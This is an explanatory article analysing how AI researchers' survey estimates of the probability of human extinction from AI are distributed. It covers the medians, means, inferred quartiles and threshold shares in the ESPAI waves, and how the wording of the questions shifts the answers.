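# The distribution of AI researchers' estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI

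## The surveys, the questions and how to read a spread of answers

Since 2016, AI researchers have answered survey questions about how likely AI is to cause human extinction or something about as bad. The best-known summary of their answers is a median of 5%, which is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. The answers vary widely. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, put the chance at 10% or more. On the one question that everybody received, about 42% put it below 5%. Some respondents wrote zero, and some wrote 50% or higher.

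Most of the detailed evidence on this disagreement comes from one series, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports a median of 5% for "extremely bad" outcomes in both 2016 and 2022. It also reports that another survey, by Zhang and colleagues, got 2% from a similar question.

### The four waves

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run ESPAI four times. The survey had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. These counts accompany *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, its report on the latest wave.

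The survey invites researchers who have recently published at leading AI venues, mostly conferences, since machine-learning researchers publish more there than in journals. The organisers don't vet them for seniority or knowledge of AI risk. The first two waves went to researchers who had published at two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2022 the organisers wrote to only a random half of them, because they were sharing the email addresses with another survey. In 2023 they tried to reach everyone who had published the year before at any of six venues (the original two plus ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*). They collected about 21,800 names and found addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 18,459 worked. Of the people at those working addresses, 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question. This response rate is low enough that the results could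 have non-response bias, the error that arises when people who answer a survey hold different views from those who do not.

The change of venues probably does not distort comparisons between 2022 and 2023 much. Grace and colleagues checked the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, 58% of the total, and found their opinions very similar to those of the full sample.

No respondent sees the whole survey. To fit in more questions, the organisers show each question to a random fraction of respondents, between 5% and 50% for most questions, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. When a question in a survey of 2,778 people has 655 answers, most of the other respondents never saw it, though a reader may assume they skipped it. Because respondents are chosen at random to see each question, the 655 are a fair sample of all the respondents. Random assignment also lets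 the organisers test their wording. If two random groups get different wordings of a question and their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording is responsible.

### The four questions

One of the four questions depends on an ESPAI term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The organisers define it as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They tell respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to think about what is feasible rather than what people will adopt.

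The five-outcome question has been in the survey since 2016. It reads: "Assume for the purpose of this question that HLMI will at some point exist ..." Respondents give a probability for each of the five kinds of impact listed in the table below, and the probabilities must add to 100%. The 2016 medians come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first wave, and the 2023 figures come from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

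| Kind of impact | Median, 2016 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing) | 20% | 10% | 23% |
| On balance good | 25% | 25% | 29% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 20% | 21% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 5% | 5% | 9% |

The means add up to 100%, but the medians add up to 80% in 2016 and 75% in 2023. Each person's five numbers add up to 100%, so the means must too. The medians don't have to, because the median answers in different rows usually come from different people. A column of medians therefore doesn't show a typical researcher's opinion, and it may not match anyone's answers.

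Respondents answer each of the three extinction questions with one probability. All three questions begin "What probability do you put on", followed by a cause and then the outcome, "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differ in the cause and in whether a time limit follows.

| Version | Cause | Time limit | Answers, 2022 | Answers, 2023 |
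|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | "future AI advances" | none | 149 | 1,321 |
| Loss-of-control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | none | 162 | 661 |
| 100-year | "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | not in the survey | 655 |

In 2023 the organisers assigned every respondent the five-outcome question and one of the three extinction questions. Roughly half got the general version and a quarter got each of the other two. Respondents had to answer the five-outcome question before they could move on, and it received 2,704 answers. The three extinction questions together received 2,637, from 95% of respondents. In 2022 only about 150 people answered each version, so claims about the shape of that year's answers are less reliable.

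Each respondent answered at most one of the extinction questions, so we can compare the group that saw the 100-year version with the group that saw the general one, but we can't tell how any individual's answer would have changed. This matters because the general question includes both extinction within 100 years and extinction through loss of control, so a consistent person would never give either of the narrower versions a higher probability than the general one. AI Impacts relies on this when it argues that, if the median researcher puts 5% on extinction in the next 100 years, the median for all time must be at least 5%. The argument works for a consistent person, but it is less clear that respondents as a group are consistent across wordings, because the loss-of-control version had a median of 10% in 2023 and the broader general version only 5%.

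The five-outcome question asks respondents to assume that HLMI will exist. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that HLMI will ever exist, and a 20% chance that it goes extremely badly if it does, should therefore answer 20%, although their overall probability of catastrophe by that route is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. The three extinction questions don't make this assumption. None of the four questions asks about extinction alone, so "extinction estimate" is only shorthand for the answers. The five-outcome question gives extinction as its example of an "extremely bad" outcome, and the other three ask about extinction or permanent disempowerment. AI Impacts acknowledges that it does not know how much of the probability people place on literal extinction, and some respondents mentioned other disasters in their written comments.

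### A five-person example

Suppose that five researchers answer the general question with 2%, 3%, 5%, 15% and 50%.

The median is the middle answer, 5%. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people, which is 75/5, or 15%. The quartiles are the answers one quarter and three quarters of the way up the list, here 3% and 15%. The distance between them, 12 percentage points, is the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the answers and leaves out the extremes.

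The standard deviation measures how far answers typically lie from the mean. To calculate it, we square each person's distance from the mean of 15 (−13, −12, −10, 0 and 35), average the squares to get 327.6, and take the square root, which is about 18 points. Most of this comes from the person whose distance is 35, because squaring makes one large distance count for much more than several small ones.

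These five answers have a right skew because most are low and a minority of high ones stretches the distribution upward. If the most worried person said 90% instead of 50%, the median and both quartiles would not change, but the mean would rise to 23% and the standard deviation to about 34 points. With skewed answers, the standard deviation can also mislead by suggesting a symmetrical band around the mean. In the original example, one standard deviation below the mean is −3%, an impossible probability.

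### Disagreement between people and doubt within one person

The spread in this example shows how much respondents differ from one another, not how uncertain each one is. A respondent who writes 5% thinks extinction is unlikely but does not rule it out. The 5% itself expresses that doubt, and it has no range or margin of error attached. The extinction questions have no space for respondents to add how firmly they hold the number, so a 5% that took years of thought looks the same in the data as one that took ten seconds.

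A survey can show wide disagreement among researchers who are each certain, or no disagreement among researchers who are each very unsure. If a hundred researchers all answer 50%, the spread is zero, but each of them is as unsure as possible about a yes-or-no event. If half answer 0% and half answer 100%, the mean is still 50% and the spread is as wide as it can be, but none of them has any doubt.

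The five-outcome question shows some of each respondent's own uncertainty, because respondents divide 100% among several futures. In 2023, 64% of them gave some probability to both the extremely good and the extremely bad outcome. Measuring the differences between researchers, such as the gap between one's 5% and another's 40%, would not capture this uncertainty.

The error bars on Grace and colleagues' extinction results show the standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of answers. It measures how precisely the survey estimates the average. With 1,321 answers to the general question, the standard error is about one thirty-sixth of the standard deviation, so a bar can be short even when respondents disagree widely. The paper includes a similar warning about its forecasts for the arrival of HLMI, where the band around the 2023 curve is narrower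 than the 2022 one because more people answered, not because their predictions had converged.

### What "median 5%" means

A median of 5% means that at least half of the respondents answered 5% or more, and at least half answered 5% or less. Each answer is one person's estimate of the probability of extinction, so the median does not mean that 5% of researchers expect extinction.

The median answer does not show how many researchers expect extinction. Finding that number requires counting those whose answers exceed a threshold, most naturally 50%. If nineteen of twenty researchers answer 0% and one answers 100%, the median is 0%, even though 5% of the group expects extinction. If all twenty answer 5%, the median rises to 5%, but none of them expects extinction, since each thinks survival far more likely.

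News reports on the 2023 wave made a different mistake. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* presented the median answer as a view that researchers share, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes a run of January headlines on the same theme. IFLScience called the 5% a "mean" prediction, but the mean on that question was 16.2%. AI Impacts did better in its own summary, which reported both that the median respondent gave 5% or more and that a third to a half of participants gave 10% or more.

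### Where the data are

Readers can check most of this against the anonymised answers and the full set of questions, which Grace and colleagues have placed on the Open Science Framework, a public repository for research materials, under the identifier vmdny. The preregistered analysis plan for the 2023 wave is there under 8gzdr. The researchers changed the extinction answers very little before analysis. For 2023 they dropped two answers outside the range from 0 to 100 and removed stray text such as percent signs.

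The team worked in a mixture of R, SPSS and Google Sheets. AI Impacts lists a reanalysis with open-source code beside the 2023 wave. This is apparently *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), which concentrates on when respondents expect AI milestones to arrive. For the extinction questions, the raw file is a better place to start, and calculating medians, means and counts above a threshold takes little more than a spreadsheet.

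## The distribution from the lowest answers to the highest

AI Impacts subtitled its report on the newest wave, from 2024, "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests that researchers expect advanced AI earlier than before and still worry about safety. The subtitle doesn't show whether the median answer for extinction is still 5% or how widely the answers differ. The figures below are from earlier waves, not the 2024 one.

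The table lists results from newest to oldest, starting with 2023. For the five-outcome question, it includes only the probability that respondents gave to "extremely bad" outcomes. Most of the figures come from Grace and colleagues. The 2022 results for the five-outcome question are mainly from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), and the 2016 median is from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* Standard deviations (SD) and interquartile ranges (IQR) are in percentage points.

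| Wave | Question | Answers | Median | Mean | SD | IQR | Share at 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Five-outcome | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | – | – | 38% |
| 2023 | General | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23 | 19 | 47% |
| 2023 | Loss-of-control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26 | 29 | 51% |
| 2023 | 100-year | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 | 19.9 | 41% |
| 2022 | Five-outcome | 559 | 5% | 14% | – | – | 48% |
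| 2022 | General | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | 22.1 | 19 | – |
| 2022 | Loss-of-control | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | 26.2 | 29 | – |
| 2016 | Five-outcome | – | 5% | – | – | – | – |

The two extinction questions that appeared in both 2022 and 2023 got nearly the same answers each time. The mean on the general version rose by half a point, and the mean on the loss-of-control version fell by about one point. Neither change means much, because the 2022 groups were small and their means have standard errors of about two points. The interquartile ranges did not change, although the 2023 groups were four and nine times as large. So the wide spread in 2022 was probably not due to chance in which 150 or so people saw each question.

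On the general question, the standard deviation is 23 points. In a bell curve, the interquartile range is about 1.35 times the standard deviation, which would be about 31 points here, but the actual range is only 19. The middle half of respondents are closer together than they would be in a bell curve with the same standard deviation, and a good part of that standard deviation comes from people far above them. The other two extinction questions have the same pattern, most clearly the 100-year version, where a bell curve would have a range of 30 points and the actual range is 19.9.

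### Working out the quartiles

In their summary of the extinction questions, Grace and colleagues report the distance between the quartiles but not the quartiles themselves, though a reader can infer them with fair confidence.

On the general question, the lower quartile must be between 0% and the median of 5%. The upper quartile is 19 points above the lower one, so it is between 19% and 24%. Respondents could type any number (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a 2026 paper that reused the question with a Harvard audience, calls these "free-form numerical responses"), so any value in that range is possible. But people often answer 20% and seldom answer 19%, 21% or 23%. If the upper quartile is 20%, the lower one is 1%, which is also a popular answer. Any other whole-number pair, such as 2% and 21% or 5% and 24%, would require the upper quartile to be an unusual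 answer.

The same reasoning works for the other two versions. On the loss-of-control question, the upper quartile must lie between 29% and 39%. The most likely value is 30%, which puts the lower quartile at 1% again. An upper quartile of 35% would require a lower quartile of 6%, an answer few people give. On the 100-year question, the range of 19.9 points fits an upper quartile of 20% and a lower quartile of 0.1%.

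| Question, 2023 | Lower quartile (inferred) | Median | Upper quartile (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Loss-of-control | 1% | 10% | 30% |
| 100-year | 0.1% | 5% | 20% |

These quartiles are inferences from summary statistics, and sorting the answers in the public data file would check them. On the general question, the limits of 19% and 24% are safer than the exact value of 20%, which relies on the assumption that people tend to give round numbers.

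If the inference is right, at least a quarter of the 1,321 people who answered the general question, or about 330, put the probability at 1% or less, and at least another quarter put it at 20% or more. The 25th and 75th percentiles therefore differ by a factor of 20.

The 100-year version also shows that the interquartile range can hide large relative differences between low answers. Its range is less than one percentage point wider than that of the general version, even though its lower quartile is ten times smaller, because the drop from 1% to 0.1% is only 0.9 points. That drop might matter to someone deciding what to do about the risk, but it may involve few people. When many respondents give one of a handful of popular answers, a small change in how many answer below 1% can move the quartile from one of those answers to the next.

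The mean of 16.2% implies that the top quarter of answers averaged between about 39% and 59%, so they cannot all be just above the upper quartile of 20%. The lower figure assumes that everyone else gave the highest answers the inferred quartiles allow: 1% in the lowest quarter, 5% in the second and 20% in the third. Those three quarters would together contribute (1 + 5 + 20)/4, or 6.5 points, to the mean. The top quarter would have to supply the other 9.7 points, which requires an average of about 39%. If the lower three quarters instead gave the lowest answers the quartiles allow (0%, 1% and 5%), the top quarter would have to average about 59%.

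### The share at 10% or more

The share of respondents giving 10% or more was 38% on the five-outcome question, 41% on the 100-year version, 47% on the general version and 51% on the loss-of-control version. The published range of 38% to 51% covers these four results and is not a margin of error around a single one.

The loss-of-control median of 10% is double the general version's 5%, but the two sets of answers differ less than that suggests. The share of people answering 10% or more rises by only about four points, from 47% to 51%, and the median jumps because that share crosses one half. Of the 661 people who answered the loss-of-control question, about 340 gave 10% or more and about 321 gave less. If ten of the 340 had answered 5% instead, the median, which is the 331st answer from the bottom, would have been below 10%, and most likely 5%. The means differ by 3.2 points, which is more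 than chance would readily produce, so the loss-of-control wording probably does draw somewhat higher answers, though not twice as high.

AI Impacts argues that the central finding is robust because all four versions got similar answers. This reasonably supports the claim that the median researcher gives at least 5%, but it is weaker evidence that the four distributions are alike. With a median of 5%, the share of researchers who give 10% or more could be anywhere from zero to a half.

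On the five-outcome question, the median probability given to an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5% between 2022 and 2023, but the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. With 559 answers in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023, the ten-point fall in that share is more than four times its standard error, so sampling noise is not a plausible explanation.

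Answers to the extinction questions hardly moved over the same period, which suggests that researchers did not become less worried. The 2022 groups for those questions were small, but a five-point fall in the mean would probably have been visible. Grace and colleagues describe the change on the five-outcome question as a slight shift away from extreme outcomes, good or bad. The shift was uneven, though, as the mean for "extremely good" fell by only one point, from 24% to 23%. The means for "on balance good" and "more or less neutral" each rose by three points. The medians for the three middle outcomes all rose by five points, and those for the two extremes did not change. This looks more like a change in how people divided their 100% than a change in how likely they think extinction is, but the figures don't identify the cause.

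Grace and colleagues take the closeness of the two questions' medians as a hint that most of the probability respondents give to "extremely bad" outcomes is for extinction or permanent disempowerment, not milder disasters. The 2022 means supported this too, at 14% on the five-outcome question and 15.7% on the general one, but by 2023 they were 9% and 16.2%. That gap is no evidence that respondents were also counting milder disasters, which should have made their answers to the five-outcome question higher, not lower. It does mean that the two questions are not interchangeable measures of the same opinion, even when both have a median of 5%.

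### Who is above the line

A 10% threshold groups people who answer 10% with people who answer 90%, but Grace and colleagues also report results at other thresholds for the five-outcome question in 2023. About 42% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability below 5%, 20% gave it at least 5% but less than 10%, 28% gave it at least 10% but less than 25%, and the remaining one in ten gave it 25% or more. So nearly three-quarters of those who answered 10% or more gave a probability below 25%.

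On the same question, most respondents who gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, also thought advanced AI was more likely to turn out well than badly. Of all respondents, 68.3% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 48.4% of these optimists gave at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome. That is 33% of all respondents. Since 57.8% of all respondents gave at least 5%, optimists make up about 57% of that group.

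Someone who gives more than 50% to an extremely bad outcome can't be an optimist in this sense, because less than 50% is left for the good ones. But a respondent who gives it 5% or 10% can be. For example, someone who gave 10% to "extremely bad", 10% to "on balance bad", 20% to "neutral" and 60% to the two good outcomes would count both as an optimist and as one of the 38%.

### "More than 10%" and "10% or more"

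Grace and colleagues describe the threshold inconsistently. In their discussion of the extinction questions, they write that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents estimated "a greater than 10% chance", but they write "10% or higher" in the caption of the accompanying chart and "at least a 10% chance" in the abstract. An answer of exactly 10% counts only under the last two wordings.

The published shares must count people who answered 10% or more, so the wording "greater than" is a mistake. The median answer to the loss-of-control question is 10%, so no more than half of the answers can be above 10%, but the published share is 51.4%. That share can't belong to either of the other extinction questions, because their medians are 5% and no more than half of the answers to each can be above even 5%.

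Confusing "10% or more" with "more than 10%" matters because 10% is one of the most popular answers, and only the first wording includes the people who gave it. The same mistake would be harmless at 13%, since hardly anyone answers exactly 13%. If, for illustration, 15 of every 100 people answered the general question with exactly 10%, the share at 10% or more would still be 47%, but the share above 10% would be 32%. Headlines based on the same answers could then read "nearly half" or "fewer than a third", depending on the wording.

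The summary statistics give only a range for the share of respondents who answered above 10%. If the inferred quartile is right, at least a quarter of respondents to the general question gave 20% or more, so the share is between 25% and 47%. On the loss-of-control question, it is between 25% and 50%. The range is widest on the five-outcome question, from about 10% to 38%, because only one in ten respondents gave 25% or more. Counting the exact 10% answers in the data file would replace these ranges with single figures.

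Both wordings also appear outside the paper. AI Impacts used "10% or more" in its written summary of the 2023 results, but "over 10%" in a post on 4 January 2024. The news site DailyAI reproduced that post directly below its own sentence about "at least a 10% chance". *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, cited the AI Impacts finding as roughly 40% of respondents giving a ">10%" chance of a "catastrophic" outcome, which is a looser term than extinction or permanent disempowerment.

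The distinction between "at least" and "more than" may matter even more at 5%. In 2023, 57.8% of respondents to the five-outcome question gave at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome. The median was 5%, so no more than half gave more than 5%, and the true share is between 38% and 50%.

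## How the form of the question changes the spread

Nearly every ESPAI respondent in 2023 answered the five-outcome question and, at the end of the survey, one of the three extinction questions. The median answer was 5% for both the worst of the five outcomes and the general extinction question, but the means were 9% and 16.2% respectively. The organisers chose at random who got the general question, so the gap between the means doesn't come from different kinds of people answering. Few people can have changed their minds between the two questions either, since Grace and colleagues estimated that the whole survey took a median of 16 minutes.

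### One box or five

The gap comes from the highest answers. If the quartiles inferred earlier are right, the most worried quarter of respondents gave an average of at least 39% on the general question. On the five-outcome question, the most worried quarter averaged at most about 27%. The mean on that question was 9%, and the other respondents contributed at least 2.3 points of it, even if they all gave the lowest answer that the published bands allow (0%, 5% or 10%). That leaves at most 6.7 points for the most worried quarter, or an average of about 27%.

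Requiring answers to add up to 100% could hold down high estimates by making people account for the other outcomes. Someone who types 60% into a single box doesn't have to think about what makes up the other 40%. On the five-outcome question, the same person may want to give each of the other four outcomes 15%. The total would then be 120%, and the 60% is the obvious number to reduce.

People who are unsure may also start from an even split. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that people who assign probabilities to a list of possibilities lean towards an equal share for each. An equal share is 20% with five outcomes and 50% with a single event that either happens or doesn't, so an unsure respondent would tend to give a lower number in the five-outcome format.

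No ESPAI experiment isolates the effect of the fixed total. The two questions also describe the bad outcome differently and come at different points in the survey, and only the five-outcome question assumes that HLMI will exist. A test of the fixed total alone would randomly give respondents either five boxes or two ("extinction or similar" and "anything else") and keep everything else the same.

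The HLMI assumption, at least, is unlikely to explain the gap. Suppose someone thinks HLMI is 90% likely to exist and puts the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 9% if it does. That adds 0.9 × 9, or 8.1 points, to their overall probability of catastrophe. To reach 16.2%, they need another 8.1 points from futures without HLMI, including those in which weaker AI kills everyone first. Those futures are only 10% likely, so AI would have to end or disempower humanity in 81% of them, which hardly anyone can believe.

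The 2022 results weaken the fixed-total explanation. If the format holds down high answers, it should have done so that year too, but the means were 14% and 15.7%, a gap smaller than the standard error of the general mean (about two points). The fixed total may still matter, but it can't fully explain the 2023 results.

### Naming a cause

The general question covers extinction whether people lose control of AI or someone uses it to, say, design a virus. The loss-of-control question covers only the first possibility, yet respondents as a group gave it higher answers. The table compares the mean for each narrower version with the mean for the general version in the same year. The intervals, calculated from the standard deviations and group sizes that Grace and colleagues report, allow for chance in who got which question.

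| Version and year | Difference from the general mean (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Loss-of-control, 2023 | +3.2 | +0.9 to +5.5 |
| Loss-of-control, 2022 | +4.8 | −0.6 to +10.2 |
| 100-year, 2023 | −1.8 | −3.9 to +0.3 |

The 2022 difference could be chance on its own, but a difference in the same direction appeared in the much larger 2023 groups.

Each respondent saw only one of these versions, so nobody contradicted themselves. Random assignment makes the groups alike in their opinions, apart from chance. If every respondent would have given loss of control a probability no higher than the general one, the loss-of-control group's mean should not have been clearly higher. So at least some respondents would probably have given the narrower question a higher number than the broader one if they had answered both without comparing them. The survey can't show who they are or how many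 there are.

The wording may have an effect larger than 3.2 points, because consistent answers to the narrower question would probably be lower than answers to the general one. If researchers believed that two-thirds of the risk comes from loss of control, for example, a consistent mean for the narrower question would be 10.8%, and the wording would have added 8.6 points.

Naming a cause makes an event seem more likely because it gives people a story to imagine. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, asked one group how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people that year, and another group how likely it was that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The average answer was 2.2% for any flood and 3.1% for a flood caused by an earthquake, although the second event is a special case of the first.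 In ESPAI, "future AI advances" leaves respondents to think of a route to extinction themselves, whereas "human inability to control" supplies one. The effect is smaller there, with the loss-of-control mean about 20% higher than the general one, compared with about 40% for the flood.

Some respondents may instead have read "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing human extinction" as the probability of extinction if humans can't control these systems. Someone who thinks loss of control is 40% likely, and would have a 25% chance of causing extinction, should answer 10% on the intended reading and 25% on this one. A modest number of respondents who read the question this way could raise the mean, even if everyone's answers were consistent.

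Most of the difference between the two versions of the question is in the upper half of the distribution. The inferred lower quartile is 1% on both, but the inferred upper quartile rises from 20% to 30% when the question names loss of control. Naming it seems to make little difference to people who think extinction is nearly impossible.

This effect is small compared with the effect of wording on the same survey's forecasts of dates. In 2023, respondents who named a year for each of three fixed probabilities put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. But when Grace and colleagues added an example about bias to their description of AI safety research, answers about how much to prioritise it did not change measurably. The next section covers the largest wording effect on extinction estimates, which comes from an experiment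 where members of the public gave answers in the form "1 in X".

### Adding a time limit

The 100-year version is also narrower than the general one, and its answers are lower, as consistency requires. The 1.8-point difference between the means could be chance. But 41% of respondents gave 10% or more, compared with 47% for the general version, a difference of about two and a half standard errors, so the time limit probably lowers some answers.

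Taken at face value, the means imply that researchers place 14.4/16.2, or about 89%, of the risk within the next 100 years. Whether this is reasonable depends on when they expect AI to become dangerous. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, but did not reach 50% for machines being able to do every human *occupation* until 2116. Most of the risk should fall within those 100 years if the danger comes with HLMI, but nearly half could fall later if it comes with the automation of every occupation. In that case, the 100-year mean should be much lower than it is.

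Respondents may also have paid little attention to the time limit. A survey could test this by giving another random group a limit of 20 years. If the mean stayed close to 14%, people were probably not adjusting their answers for time.

Adding a time limit to the question lowered the answers slightly, while naming a cause raised them. This may be because a named cause suggests how extinction might happen and a time limit doesn't.

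### Why one mean fell and the other didn't

Between 2022 and 2023, the mean for the worst of the five outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, while the mean on the general extinction question rose from 15.7% to 16.2%. Researchers from the four added venues might have lowered the first mean. Grace and colleagues' detailed comparison of old and new venues doesn't rule this out, because it covers forecasts of when AI will reach milestones, not estimates of risk.

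The four added venues are unlikely to explain the lower mean on the five-outcome question. If the 58% of respondents from the original two venues still averaged 14%, the other 42% would need to average about 2% to bring the overall mean down to 9%. By the same calculation, that 42% would need to average about 17% on the general extinction question. It is hard to see why the same group would give such different answers to the two questions.

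Because the 2022 group was small, the comparison could miss a fall in the mean answer to the general extinction question, but only a modest one. The 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 3.3 percentage points to a rise of 4.3.

The share of respondents who finished the survey also rose, from 73% in 2022 to 95% in 2023. If those who dropped out in 2022 were less worried than those who finished, dropout would have raised that year's means. But the extinction questions came last, so dropout should have affected them at least as much, and the means for those questions should have fallen in 2023 too.

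The format didn't change between the two years, so it can't have caused the fall by itself, but it could have made the five-outcome answers sensitive to something that didn't affect the extinction answers. A person who starts to think an ordinary, mixed future is more likely has to take the extra points from another outcome, even if their answer to the extinction question would stay the same. "On balance good" and "more or less neutral" did gain, but nearly all of the points they gained came from the worst outcome. A general shift away from extremes should have taken points from the best outcome too.

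A new question in the 2023 survey may have contributed to the lower mean for extinction. It asked about half of the respondents to rate their concern about eleven scenarios, including deepfakes, inequality and engineered viruses. According to AI Impacts, it came before the five-outcome question. Thinking about everyday harms might lead people to picture a bad future as something milder than extinction. If so, the mean for "on balance bad" should have risen, but it barely changed. The effect would also have to be very large. If the half who didn't see the scenarios still averaged 14%, the half who did would need to average 4% to bring the overall mean down to 9%. The organisers assigned the scenarios at random, so anyone with the public data file can test this explanation by comparing the two halves.

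None of these explanations is satisfying, but a shift in how people filled in the middle outcomes fits better than a change in the sample or chance, mainly because it doesn't require the extinction answers to have changed. If the 2024 wave's five-outcome mean is again near 9% and its general mean near 16%, the gap is probably a lasting feature of the two formats, and 2022 was the exception. If the five-outcome mean is back near 14%, something peculiar to 2023 is the more likely explanation. AI Impacts' announcement of the 2024 results includes neither figure.

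### The 2% median in 2019

In 2019, between the first two ESPAI waves, Zhang and colleagues invited 2,652 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018 to take a survey, and 524 took part. Grace and colleagues report that the median probability for "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" was 2%. The other medians were 20% for "extremely good", 27% for "on balance good", 16% for "more or less neutral" and 10% for "on balance bad", all close to ESPAI's 2016 results.

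AI Impacts describes Zhang and colleagues' question as similar but not identical to its own. The outcome labels match, and the main difference is the kind of AI respondents had to assume. Zhang and colleagues asked about machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than a typical paid worker, whereas ESPAI's HLMI can do every task better and more cheaply. People may reasonably see less danger in the weaker system, but nobody has tested how much this definition matters by giving each version to a random half of one sample.

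The drop from 5% to 2% may also overstate the difference in opinion. In the 2023 wave of ESPAI, 57.8% of respondents gave the worst outcome a probability of at least 5%. If that share were eight points lower, the median would fall below 5%, and if few people choose 3% or 4%, it could be 2%. The researchers in 2019 may have been somewhat less worried, but a median of 2% doesn't show that they were less than half as worried.

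Some surveys don't ask for a probability. In 2022, Michael and colleagues asked computational linguists whether it was "plausible" that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Of the 327 who took part, 36% agreed and 64% disagreed. Nuclear war is a lower bar than extinction, so this group may be less worried than ESPAI's respondents, but the answers also depend on what each person means by "plausible". Someone who puts the risk at 5% could agree or disagree, so the results don't show the spread of respondents' estimates.

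### Extinction or disempowerment

The extinction questions combine extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", although respondents may think the two have very different probabilities. Extinction is fairly clear, but disempowerment could mean that machines keep a few survivors in captivity, or that people live comfortably while AI systems make all the important decisions. Some respondents might also count a future in which automation leaves most people economically powerless, a scenario that 47% of those asked in 2023 thought deserved substantial or extreme concern.

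The word "similarly" should exclude the milder cases, but respondents have to decide where the line is. Their answers can therefore differ even when they agree about what will happen. Suppose two researchers both believe there is a 2% chance that AI kills everyone and another 18% chance that it permanently takes over most decisions while people live on in comfort. If only one of them thinks the second outcome is as severe as extinction, that researcher will answer 20% and the other will answer 2%.

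In AI Impacts' FAQ, Katja Grace lists this among the survey's significant limitations. She explains that the team chose the broader wording because it cares about any scenario that effectively ends humanity, even if some people survive. She argues that the distinction doesn't matter for many purposes, but accepts that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead if many respondents had something else in mind. She sees some evidence that literal extinction makes up a low share of the probability, citing the written comments about other disasters and her experience that AI researchers often worry more about other problems. She adds that the two terms may bring different causes to mind.

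This evidence is weak because people who write comments may not be typical. Comparisons with other surveys are also inconclusive. In a 2022 forecasting study, Karger and colleagues asked about extinction alone, by 2100. Their AI experts gave a median of 3%, lower than the 5% on ESPAI's 100-year question, but the group was so small that the 95% interval ran from 0.49% to 10%.

A survey could separate extinction from disempowerment by giving some respondents the combined question and others a question about extinction that doesn't mention disempowerment. This would be a fairer comparison than asking about each outcome separately and adding the answers. If naming loss of control raises people's estimates, naming disempowerment might too, and the sum could be higher than the answer to the combined question.

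## Answers of zero and close to zero

AI Impacts reported that in 2022, a quarter of the 559 researchers who answered the five-outcome question, or about 140 people, put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at exactly 0%. Another 48% answered 10% or more, and the remaining 27% gave answers between zero and 10%.

The median of 5% depends heavily on how many people answered zero. Of the people who gave a higher answer, 64% (48 out of every 75) answered 10% or more, so the median without the zeros would be at least 10%. The zeros still belong in the median, because researchers who think the risk is negligible are as much a part of the field as those who think it is large.

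### The share at zero on each question

The 25% figure applies to one question in one year, and the share of zeros on the extinction questions could be quite different. The published summaries for 2023 only set limits on that share.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) compared language models' answers to the general question with those of the 1,321 researchers. The middle 90% of the researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%, so at least about one researcher in twenty answered zero or a fraction small enough to round to it. The inferred lower quartile is 1%, so no more than a quarter answered below 1%. The share at zero is therefore probably between 5% and 25%, or between 66 and 330 people.

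| Wave | Question | Share answering exactly 0% | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | General | about 5% to 25% | Kauk's range and the inferred lower quartile |
| 2023 | Loss-of-control | at most 25% | inferred lower quartile of 1% |
| 2023 | 100-year | at most 25% | inferred lower quartile of 0.1% |
| 2023 | Five-outcome | at most 42% | share answering below 5% |
| 2022 | Five-outcome | 25% | AI Impacts' figure |

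The 42% for the five-outcome question in 2023 is only an upper limit on the share of zeros, because it includes answers of 1% to 4%. It is too high to show whether zeros became more or less common after 2022. AI Impacts' announcement of the 2024 results doesn't give the share of zeros for any question.

### What people may mean by zero

Some respondents may think that AI cannot cause extinction. This is a strong view on the five-outcome question, which assumes that HLMI will exist, because doubts about whether anyone will ever build it can't justify an answer of zero.

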